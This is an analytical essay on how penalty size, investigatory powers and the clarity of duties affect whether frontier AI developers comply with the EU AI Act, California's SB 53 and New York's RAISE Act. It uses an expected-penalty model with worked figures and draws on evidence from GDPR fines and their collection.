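# Penalty size, investigatory powers and rule content: what makes AI developers comply with safety obligations

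## The three levers and the laws that now bind frontier AI developers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. For years they managed the severe risks of those models under voluntary commitments. The European Union, California and New York have now written much of that practice into law. Developers must publish how they manage severe risks, disclose what their assessments found, and report serious incidents to a public authority. Compliance depends on enforcement, and lawmakers disagree about where enforcement is weakest. Fines may be too small to deter companies of this size. Authorities may lack the powers to find out that a company skipped a test. Or the duties may be too vague for anyone, including the company, to tell what would violate them.

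Lawmakers fought over penalty size, investigatory powers and rule content while drafting the two American laws. California cut the maximum civil penalty in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A California State Assembly committee analysis says an earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow; the enacted law requires no audits. The final amendment to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act divided the maximum penalties by ten, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that audits and whistleblower protections were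 also dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul's stated objection was to the wording of the act's broad obligations, which she described as "without adequate specificity" in a signing memorandum quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The enacted American laws carry fines a tenth the size of those in earlier drafts and require no outside audits. How much this reduces compliance depends on what was keeping developers from complying. If nobody can detect a violation, a fine ten times larger would do very little to improve compliance.

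### The levers

Penalty size is how much a firm loses if an authority sanctions it, whether the law sets this as an amount of money or a share of turnover. The equivalent for a tram passenger is the fine for riding without a ticket.

Investigatory powers are legal powers to demand documents, inspect, test models and question staff. They are meant to raise certainty, which is the probability that an authority detects, establishes and sanctions a violation. Ticket inspectors on a tram serve the same purpose.

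Rule content is what a duty requires, how precisely it states the requirement, and which activities it covers. In the tram example, it corresponds to the fare map. If the map doesn't make clear whether the airport stop is in zone 2 or zone 3, riders will sometimes buy the wrong ticket, even with bigger fines or more inspectors. Duties take two broad forms: rules, which fix in advance what a company must do, such as "report within 72 hours", and standards, such as "an adequate level of cybersecurity", which leave that to be judged afterwards.

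Coverage can matter as much as precision. The statute archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) only where death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights and nobody was killed or injured, the act would not require the developer to report the theft, and larger fines or more capable inspectors would not change that.

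The levers also depend on one another. Investigators need the threat of a penalty when developers refuse to hand over evidence, and regulators need rules clear enough for a penalty to survive a dispute. It is therefore useful to ask which lever is the binding constraint for a given duty, meaning the one that has to change before changing the others does any good.

### What the laws contain

Maximum penalties vary widely. The EU's AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. The final form of New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). South Korea's fines are small by comparison, and Japan's law has none.

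| Regime | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Investigatory powers | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose AI (duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026) | All models: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Demand documents; test models, with access to code and weights; request mitigation, restriction or recall | European Commission, through its AI Office |
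| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; transparency report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation | None in the act, which provides for filings and protects whistleblowers | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | No inspection or audit power; a new office may add reporting requirements by regulation | Attorney General; the new office for disclosure statements |
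| South Korea, AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | Risk management for the largest models; labelling of AI output | Small administrative fines | The ministry may demand materials and inspect | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act (2025) | Cooperation with government AI policy | None | Government may study incidents and give guidance | No body with power to sanction |

### The European Union: deep powers, a high ceiling

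Duties under the AI Act depend on the type of model. A provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is a company that places a broadly capable model on the EU market. *Article 53* requires every such provider to keep technical records for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

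The Act places heavier duties on models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The threshold in the American laws is ten times as high. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists the four extra duties: evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing; assessing and mitigating systemic risks; reporting serious incidents without undue delay; and securing the model and its physical infrastructure.

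The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, alone enforces all of this. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) contrasts this with EU data protection law, which national authorities enforce and under which they must cooperate on cross-border cases. The Office's powers escalate, starting with Article 91, under which it can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* (European Commission) lets it evaluate the model itself or send in independent experts. Finally, *Article 93* (European Commission) lets it request mitigation measures or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

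The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules of July 2026, provides for unusually deep access, covering weights, source code, the hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a prima facie finding of infringement.

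Articles 91 to 93 give officials no right to search a provider's offices or question its staff. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, gives the AI Office the full powers of a market surveillance authority, but according to a European Parliament summary, these apply only to AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group. The powers would cover a developer's chatbot but would not clearly cover how the developer handles an unreleased model.

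A developer can be fined for infringing the Act, withholding or falsifying information, ignoring a requested measure, or refusing access to a model. The ceiling for all four is the higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing information or access, but the consolidated Article 101 contains no such tier. €15 million exceeds 3% of turnover only for firms with a turnover below €500 million, so the percentage sets the ceiling for the largest developers. Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion. The 3% rate is lower than the 4% in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the 6% in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

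Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes, and the AI Office has said its preferred first tool is "technical compliance dialogues". Staffing is also a limit, because legal access to a model's weights raises certainty only if someone is available to examine them. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small, and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that GPAI supervision grow to at least 160 staff by 2030.

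### California and New York: filings, insiders and a small fine

SB 53 applies to frontier models, defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. Roughly every quarter, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.

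The act does not empower any authority to inspect developers, audit them or test their models, so the state relies on what developers file and what insiders disclose. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a violation to the Attorney General. In court, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

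The penalty is light. Its $1 million ceiling is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it can reach, and negligible for Alphabet. The total could depend heavily on how a court counts violations, because the ceiling applies "per violation" and the act does not define what counts as one. A developer that skips a promised safeguard for sixty days may have committed one violation or sixty. The civil penalty also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report critical incidents too, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

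New York copied most of this text but changed some parts that affect enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act at the developers' expense and may write regulations, including further reporting requirements. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the statement covers little more than identity, addresses, ownership and contacts. The specific penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid contribution to the office's costs.

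### South Korea, Japan and other countries without a frontier developer

South Korea has binding duties but fines that a frontier developer would hardly notice, while Japan has chosen guidance and cooperation. Comparing developers' behaviour in these countries with their behaviour in the EU is a weak test of whether large fines matter, because the same model usually serves all of these markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views of how far European rules reach. One is that a developer can cheaply keep separate paperwork for each market, so European rules affect only Europe. The other is that safety measures apply to the model itself and customising it for each market costs too much, so European rules become the global baseline. If the second view is right, developers may behave well in Japan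 because of European fines.

Schwab and colleagues find that, across twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds.

### The developer writes part of the rule

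A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Both American laws require large developers to write one and penalise them for departing from it. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, and the security of unreleased weights. It lets the company set the thresholds, such as the level of skill with pathogens that requires safeguards, and choose the safeguards themselves, but the company is then legally bound by what it chooses.

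The company can also change its framework without any authority's approval. It must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change.

This gives a developer worried about penalties a reason to write a vague framework, since a detailed one contains more promises to break. Larger fines strengthen that reason. Identical conduct can also be a violation at one company and lawful at its competitor, depending on what each has promised. New York's act provides some defence against empty frameworks. It requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California's text uses only "describes how" and "approaches", and the new office could build on New York's wording through regulation.

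In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers to mitigate systemic risk, whatever they have written in their own safety frameworks. They may demonstrate compliance through the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to adopt such a framework. Providers that don't sign the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A provider that fully followed a weak framework could therefore still infringe the Act. The infringement would be hard to prove, because someone would have to establish how much mitigation was enough, and the Act sets no numerical threshold.

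### Why data protection, antitrust and environmental law

The frontier AI laws are too new to show which lever matters, and they cover very few firms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number under SB 53 at roughly five to eight. Evidence on enforcement has to come mainly from fields with a long history of sanctions against large companies. Antitrust authorities were fining cartels well before 2000, and environmental agencies have pursued industrial polluters since the 1970s. Data protection laws are about as old as modern environmental law, but very large fines in Europe came only after the GDPR took effect in 2018.

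The three fields are useful to compare because their violations come to light in different ways. Cartel members keep their agreement secret, so authorities depend heavily on surprise inspections and on leniency programmes, which offer immunity or a reduced fine to a firm that reports its own violation. Pollution leaves physical traces that an agency can detect by sampling the river below a factory, and many permits require the factory to measure its own discharges. Breaches of data protection law often come to light because the people affected complain or because firms must notify the authority of a data breach.

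Frontier AI shares features with each of these areas. Incident reporting works much like breach notification. An Article 92 evaluation resembles testing a river for pollution, except that pollutants have legal limits in milligrams per litre and no comparable figure exists for a dangerous model. A skipped internal test is as well hidden as a price-fixing call, but it happens inside a single company, so regulators have to rely on employees to reveal it rather than on a co-conspirator confessing first.

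### What would count as compliance

"Safety behaviour" can mean three things. The first is filing documents, such as publishing a transparency report with every required heading filled in on the day a new model is released. The second is following one's own framework. For example, a developer that promised an outside test for help with biological weapons before any release must run that test. The third is making the model less likely to help someone build a weapon than it would have been without the law. A company can do well on the first two without improving on the third if it promised little in its framework.

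Publishing a report, running a promised test and reducing risk differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can check online whether a report exists, although Brookings asks whether such reports will "drift toward boilerplate". Only people inside the company, or an authority with strong powers, can check whether the promised test took place. Reduced risk is hard to establish even with full access to the model, because the harms in question are rare and may not occur often enough to count.

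The laws penalize breaches of different obligations unevenly. California's SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum penalty for a missing document and for a departure from the framework, but the missing document is far easier to prove. The EU's Article 55 goes further and makes mitigation itself a duty that the Commission can enforce with a fine. SB 53 mentions that aim only in its opening findings, which carry no penalty and in which the Legislature observes that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

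## How a penalty enters a company's decision

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to commission an outside test before every release. The test is expensive and the launch date is close. The threat of a fine for skipping the test will influence the company only if the company might have to pay and running the test would make that less likely.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) sets out economists' standard account of lawbreaking, which treats it as an ordinary economic choice. People break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have different costs and benefits from other people but need not have different motives. The account arguably fits companies better than individual offenders, because companies employ people to work out costs and benefits.

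### The expected penalty

In the model that Polinsky and Shavell (2005) present in their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a party violates the law when its gain from doing so exceeds the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. For a company with a safety obligation, the gain is the compliance cost it avoids. If skipping a test would save a company $10 million and carry a 10% chance of a $50 million fine, the expected penalty is $5 million, so the company skips the test.

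In this simple version, deterrence depends only on the probability of a fine multiplied by its size, so a 10% chance of a $50 million fine deters exactly as much as a 50% chance of a $10 million fine. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy would be an enormous fine that almost nobody pays, because investigators and courts cost money while a larger fine costs the state next to nothing. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result, with the fine capped at the offender's wealth, and then discuss several reasons to set it lower.

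Raising the probability of conviction and raising the fine are interchangeable only for someone who is indifferent to risk. Becker showed that a risk-averse offender responds more to a larger fine than to an equal percentage increase in the probability of conviction, while a risk-loving offender responds more to the probability. People with judicial experience commonly believe that certainty deters more than severity, which in Becker's framework would mean that offenders like risk. Whether they are right is an empirical question. A large company is probably close to indifferent to risk, at least for fines that don't threaten its survival.

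A company's decision also depends on how likely it believes a penalty is. Polinsky and Shavell point out that raising the true probability from 10% to 15% may deter nobody for some time if offenders are slow to notice. Frontier developers have very little enforcement history on which to base an estimate.

### Adding the clarity of the duty

So far the model has penalty size and certainty but no place for rule content, because it assumes that an authority that investigates always reaches the right answer. Polinsky and Shavell relax this by adding two kinds of error, mistaken acquittal and mistaken conviction. Four quantities are then enough to include all three levers, along with the cost of compliance, c:

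- p is the probability that an authority investigates and establishes the facts.
- v is the probability that it then finds a violating company in breach.
- k is the probability that it finds a complying company in breach.
- F is the penalty.

A company that violates the duty expects to pay pvF. A company that complies pays c, and still expects to pay pkF because the authority may wrongly find it in breach. Complying is cheaper if c + pkF is less than pvF, which rearranges to:

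c < p(v − k)F

Polinsky and Shavell write the middle term equivalently as one minus the sum of the two error probabilities. They credit the economist Png (1986) with first emphasising the less obvious half of the result, that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, because a company that may be fined even when it complies has less to gain from complying.

A clearer duty widens the gap between v and k. For "report within 72 hours", the gap should be close to 1, because an investigator with the timestamps can hardly get the answer wrong. For "adequate mitigation", competent experts may disagree about the same facts, so there is a real chance that a careful company will lose or a careless one will win. If v equals k, compliance gives a company no protection, so no fine, however large, will make it comply.

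Poor investigators can also narrow the gap, so the gap doesn't measure drafting alone. The formula also describes a yes-or-no choice, whereas a company that can vary how much care it takes may respond to a vague standard by doing more than the law requires, to be safe.

### A worked example

The figures are illustrative. A developer has an annual turnover of $30 billion, so the EU AI Act's 3% ceiling permits a fine of up to $900 million. In the table, the incentive to comply is p(v − k)F, the most the company would spend on compliance to avoid the fine. For the clear duty, v is 0.9 and k is 0.1. For the vague duty, they are 0.6 and 0.4.

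| Situation | p | v − k | Fine | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear duty | 0.3 | 0.8 | $900 million | $216 million |
| Vague duty | 0.3 | 0.2 | $900 million | $54 million |
| Vague duty, larger fine | 0.3 | 0.2 | $1.67 billion | $100 million |
| Vague duty, certain investigation | 1 | 0.2 | $900 million | $180 million |
| Clear duty, rare investigation | 0.01 | 0.8 | $900 million | $7.2 million |
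| Clear duty, $1 million cap | 0.3 | 0.8 | $1 million | $240,000 |

Now suppose the duty requires a safeguard that costs $100 million. Under the clear duty, the company installs it, because skipping it would save $100 million but add $216 million in expected fines. Under the vague duty, skipping it would add only $54 million in expected fines, so the company skips it, even though the maximum fine and the chance of an investigation are unchanged.

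To restore compliance through the fine alone, lawmakers would have to raise it to about $1.67 billion, or 5.6% of turnover. That is above a 4% ceiling like the GDPR's but within a 6% ceiling like the Digital Services Act's, provided the authority imposed nearly the maximum. Lawmakers could instead keep the fine as it is and either raise p, the rate of successful investigations, from 0.3 to about 0.56, or sharpen the duty enough to widen the gap between v and k from 0.2 to 0.37. The model doesn't show which of these changes would be easiest. Nearly doubling p takes staff and access, while sharpening the duty requires somebody to know what adequate mitigation is.

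Because the levers multiply, improving one adds little incentive while another is near zero. With a clear duty but only a 1% chance of investigation, tripling the fine to $2.7 billion raises the incentive from $7.2 million to $21.6 million, about a fifth of what the safeguard costs. Keeping the original fine but raising the chance of investigation to 30% increases the incentive to $216 million.

A larger fine may also change the other terms. Polinsky and Shavell note that high sanctions can make juries less likely to convict and lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. If the threat of a $1.67 billion fine led the developer to spend enough on lawyers and discreet record-keeping to cut p from 0.3 to 0.16, the incentive under the vague duty would return to roughly $54 million.

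### The same sums under a $1 million cap

SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation can be enough to make a company file a report that costs $100,000 in staff time. With p at 0.3 and a clear duty, the incentive is $240,000 and the company files. If the duty is vague, the incentive drops to $60,000 and the company doesn't file, so clearer wording alone would change its decision. For a report that has to appear on a public website, p should be much higher than 0.3.

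Reporting an incident may cost a developer more than staff time. If the report reveals that the developer broke a promise in its safety framework, the developer risks a second penalty, and it will weigh that risk when deciding whether to report.

The cap keeps the incentive far below the cost of the $100 million safeguard. Even with certain investigation and no errors, the incentive is $1 million, a hundredth of the cost, so better inspection or drafting cannot close the gap. Only multiple violations could raise the penalty enough, and how courts would count violations is unsettled. At an expected penalty of $240,000 per violation, a court would have to count 417 violations before the total exceeded the cost of the safeguard. Counting sixty days of non-compliance as sixty violations would bring the expected penalty to $14.4 million.

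Developers may install expensive safeguards anyway, because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity, or because their staff think it is right. The formula covers only what the fine adds to those motives.

### Harm that a company could never pay for

Besides fines, a company can face liability for the damage it causes. In principle, liability could provide much of the deterrence, since a company that has to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this fails for very large harms. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

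The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $100 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so it does not buy the safeguard, because its own expected loss is only $50 million.

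Fining a company for skipping a precaution, rather than for the resulting harm, partly solves this problem. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A $1 million fine for using the tank deters the owner as much as a $10 million fine after a rupture, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. The frontier AI laws largely follow this approach, since their fines don't depend on anyone coming to harm. In the example of the $1 trillion risk, a $216 million expected fine for skipping the safeguard would be enough, whereas the threat of bankruptcy was not. But Polinsky and Shavell note that the expected harm from an act can be hard to calculate, and for a new model nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million.

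Shavell also found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule than under strict liability, where a party that causes harm owes damages however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, proper care removes liability completely instead of just making it less likely. This advantage depends on the gap between v and k, because it shrinks if courts can't reliably tell whether a party took proper care.

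Insurance could in theory make companies take account of losses larger than they could pay themselves, but they have little reason to buy enough of it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that person would never have borne. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined rules that require companies to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance. Such rules can improve care, but they may also shut out companies that ought to be operating despite having few assets. Compulsory insurance also improves care only where insurers can observe how much care a company takes.

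*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes mandatory insurance for frontier AI developers, limited to catastrophic risks and ideally provided by a specialised mutual insurer owned by the developers it covers. The paper argues that a developer might also discount its worst outcomes because it expects a government bailout. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but this argument doesn't depend on insurance being the right remedy.

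### The cost of arriving second

In the worked example, $100 million was the price of the safeguard. If installing it also delays the release, c must include whatever the company loses by being late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a developer that holds a model back for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose the delay costs $200 million in profit, less than a tenth of one month's turnover for the company in the example. Then c is $300 million, the $216 million incentive under the clear duty is no longer enough, and the fine has to rise from $900 million to $1.25 billion.

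The cost of a delay depends on what rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: discounting (profits are worth more the sooner they come), the share of the danger that falls on others, and the contest with competitors. A rule that delays every developer equally should reduce the contest part, because nobody gains a lead, while a rule enforced against a single company increases it. A developer's decision therefore also depends on the value of p for its competitors, which the basic formula leaves out.

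In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose partly based on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain this pattern. The result suggests that a fine large enough to deter the market leader could be too small to deter the company in third place. However, the participants were people playing a simplified game, and a company with a legal department may behave differently.

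### Managers and the company's money

The formula treats the company as a single decision-maker, but an executive with a bonus tied to the launch date may decide to skip the test, and the shareholders pay the fine three years later, when the executive may have left. Trout lists managers' short-term incentives and founders' overconfidence among the distortions that lead companies to take too little care. An overconfident founder may estimate p at 0.05 when it is really 0.3.

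Economists usually answer that a fined company will discipline its own staff, and Polinsky and Shavell partly agree. A company can cut pay or dismiss people, but it can't take more from employees than they have to lose, so it may be unable to stop them from rigging bids, for example. They also cite Arlen (1994), who describes how a company may avoid monitoring its employees because whatever it discovers and reports could make it liable. A frontier developer might similarly run fewer internal evaluations or write less down. Because SB 53 gives the state no inspection powers, much of p under that law depends on records that the developer itself creates.

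### Fines that become prices

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a case in which introducing a fine made behaviour worse, whereas in everything so far a larger fine can only help. The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents who arrived more than ten minutes late 10 shekels per child, a little under $3. Average late arrivals at these centres rose from 8 a week to about 16 while the fine was in force. The centres withdrew the fine in week 17, and the average over the last four weeks was about 19. Lateness changed little at the four centres that never had a fine.

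Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data don't show which is right. In the first, parents didn't know before the fine how a centre would respond to repeated lateness, and it might have excluded their child. The fine suggested that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. In the second, parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned the favour into a service they could buy.

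The information explanation applies fairly easily to companies. Under a $1 million cap, a developer knows the largest statutory fine it can face for a violation, and could see that fine as a licence fee if the safeguard would cost $100 million. A fine under the EU's law is harder to see this way because the Commission can also restrict or recall a model, so a developer may face further consequences after paying.

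The day-care result, though, is weaker support for a general rule than its fame suggests. Detection was certain and the rule was perfectly clear, so the study tested only a very small F, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the study into a survey that described the situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness that people expected of themselves, and the moral shift that Gneezy and Rustichini had proposed did not appear. People may be less punctual than they say they would be, so the survey doesn't refute the field study, but it makes it risky to assume that small fines generally backfire.

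### What models of AI safety investment assume about enforcement

Several recent papers model how much AI developers will invest in safety, but most leave out whether developers obey the rules.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is about when profit-maximising companies would slow down to a safe pace without government intervention, so it includes no enforcer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a similar two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This is indirectly relevant to investigatory powers, because companies may find restraint easier if someone can verify what their rivals have built.

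Other models include a regulator but assume that its enforcement succeeds. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the regulator sets a minimum level of safety investment for the company that builds a general-purpose model and for the specialist that adapts it, and neither can go below the minimum. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to competing businesses, and finds that the provider may underinvest in safety because its fees don't capture the full benefit to its customers. Higher fines for accidents raise total investment. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, backed by a proper audit procedure and sufficiently large fines, and excludes catastrophic risks. In the notation used above, p and v are 1, k is 0, and F is as large as enforcement requires. Results based on these assumptions can help to choose a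 safety requirement, but they can't be used to predict whether a developer will meet it.

Work on data protection covers enforcement more fully. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of "machine unlearning", the removal of a person's data from a trained model. Audits cost money and detect violations only with some probability. The company weighs the fine and the cost of corrective work against the performance its model would lose if it deleted the data properly. The paper assumes the auditor knows the model's relevant technical characteristics in advance, citing EU model registries and GDPR investigative powers as support. A state attorney general enforcing SB 53 would not have comparable information about an unreleased frontier model.

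*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the expected-penalty model to India's data protection law and concludes that the capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. In its example, compliance costs 10 crore rupees (one crore is ten million), the maximum fine is 250 crore and the reputational loss is 100 crore. If the chance that a breach occurs and leads to a sanction is 15%, a company that ignores the law expects to lose 52.5 crore, so it complies. It would comply at any probability above about 3%. The conclusion depends heavily on compliance being cheap. If compliance cost 100 crore, the company would comply only if the probability were above about 29%, and at 15% it would break the law unless the fine rose to roughly 570 crore.

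## What larger fines have achieved

In 2015, France's data protection authority could fine a company at most €150,000. Since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, it has been able to impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which is several billion euros for the largest technology companies. This is probably the best available test of what happens when lawmakers multiply F, the penalty in the formula above, and some of the companies affected, such as Google and Meta, also develop frontier models. But the GDPR also changed companies' duties, regulators' powers and the reporting of data breaches on the same day, so the effect of larger fines is hard to isolate.

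### Data protection fines before and after 2018

The EU's earlier data protection directive left fines to member states (*The European Union general data protection regulation*, 2025). *EU General Data Protection Regulation Sanctions in Theory and in Practice* (Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas, 2021) reports that France fined Google the maximum €150,000 in 2014. Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner, put the fine at 0.0003% of Google's turnover and called it "pocket money". A fine at the GDPR's 4% ceiling would have been about 13,000 times as large. Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas think the low caps arguably explain why American technology companies complied poorly with the directive.

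Regulators took a few years to use the new ceiling. Daigle and Khan (2022), in *The Changing Tides of Data Protection Regulation and Enforcement in Europe*, counted more than 900 fines by the end of 2021, totalling €1.32 billion. Nearly 450 were below €10,000, and Luxembourg's €746 million fine against Amazon made up 57% of the total value.

GDPR fines had reached a total of €7.1 billion by 10 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) gives about €6.11 billion from 2,685 fines up to 1 March. The Amazon fine probably accounts for most of the gap. A court had annulled it by the time CMS published, and it is missing from CMS's list of the ten largest fines. Those ten add up to €4.2 billion, or 69% of the CMS total. The other fines average about €700,000.

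Even the largest fines have stayed well below the legal maximum. Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023, still the record, was about 1% of Meta's revenue in the previous year.

### How much companies have paid

Ireland's Data Protection Commission regulates most of the large American technology companies for the whole EU, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Fines* page showed €4.04 billion in fines in April 2026, of which the regulator had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Most of that came from a single €17 million fine against Meta, and the rest mainly from public bodies and smaller Irish organisations, including a credit union that paid €5,000. All ten fines above €17 million, which make up 99% of the total imposed, were under appeal.

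Under Irish law, a fine from the Data Protection Commission becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and the regulator can't collect while an appeal is pending. In 2025 the regulator imposed more than €530 million in fines, and The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that it had collected €125,000 of this. The regulator's list shows a fine of the same size, marked as collected, against a Dublin education and training board. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its use of location data, after an inquiry of more than six years. That brought the Irish total to about €4.5 billion, with barely €20 million paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

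| Fine | Amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Ireland, 2023 | €1.2 billion | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Amazon, Luxembourg, 2021 | €746 million | A court annulled it in March 2026 |
| TikTok, Ireland, 2025 | €530 million | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Meta (Instagram), Ireland, 2022 | €405 million | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Google, Ireland, 2026 | €403 million | Not payable until a court confirms it |
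| British Airways, United Kingdom | £183 million | The regulator cut it to £20 million |
| Marriott, United Kingdom | £99 million | The regulator cut it to £18.4 million |
| Meta (Facebook), Ireland, 2022 | €17 million | Paid |
| OpenAI, Italy | €15 million | A court annulled it in March 2026 |

The insurance broker Aon describes the two British reductions in a brief, which notes that the regulator reportedly took the pandemic's effect on the companies into account. CSO (2026) reports the annulment of OpenAI's fine. Courts can also reduce small fines. Belgium imposed only €2.2 million in GDPR fines over five years, and The Brussels Times' *Belgium earns close to nothing from GDPR fines* reports that its courts cancelled more than €800,000 of that and reduced other fines by €234,000.

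Appeals and delay reduce the fine, F, that a company should expect. Suppose a company has an even chance of overturning a €1.2 billion fine, would pay eight years after the decision if it lost, and discounts future payments at 8% a year. If no interest accrues, the fine is equivalent to an expected loss of about €324 million today. Only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities end in a fine at all, according to the campaign group noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*. John Edwards, the UK's Information Commissioner, has argued against relying on large fines because he expects them to have little impact and tie up his office in years of litigation, as ITPro's *GDPR fines might've dipped last year, but don't get complacent* (2025) reports.

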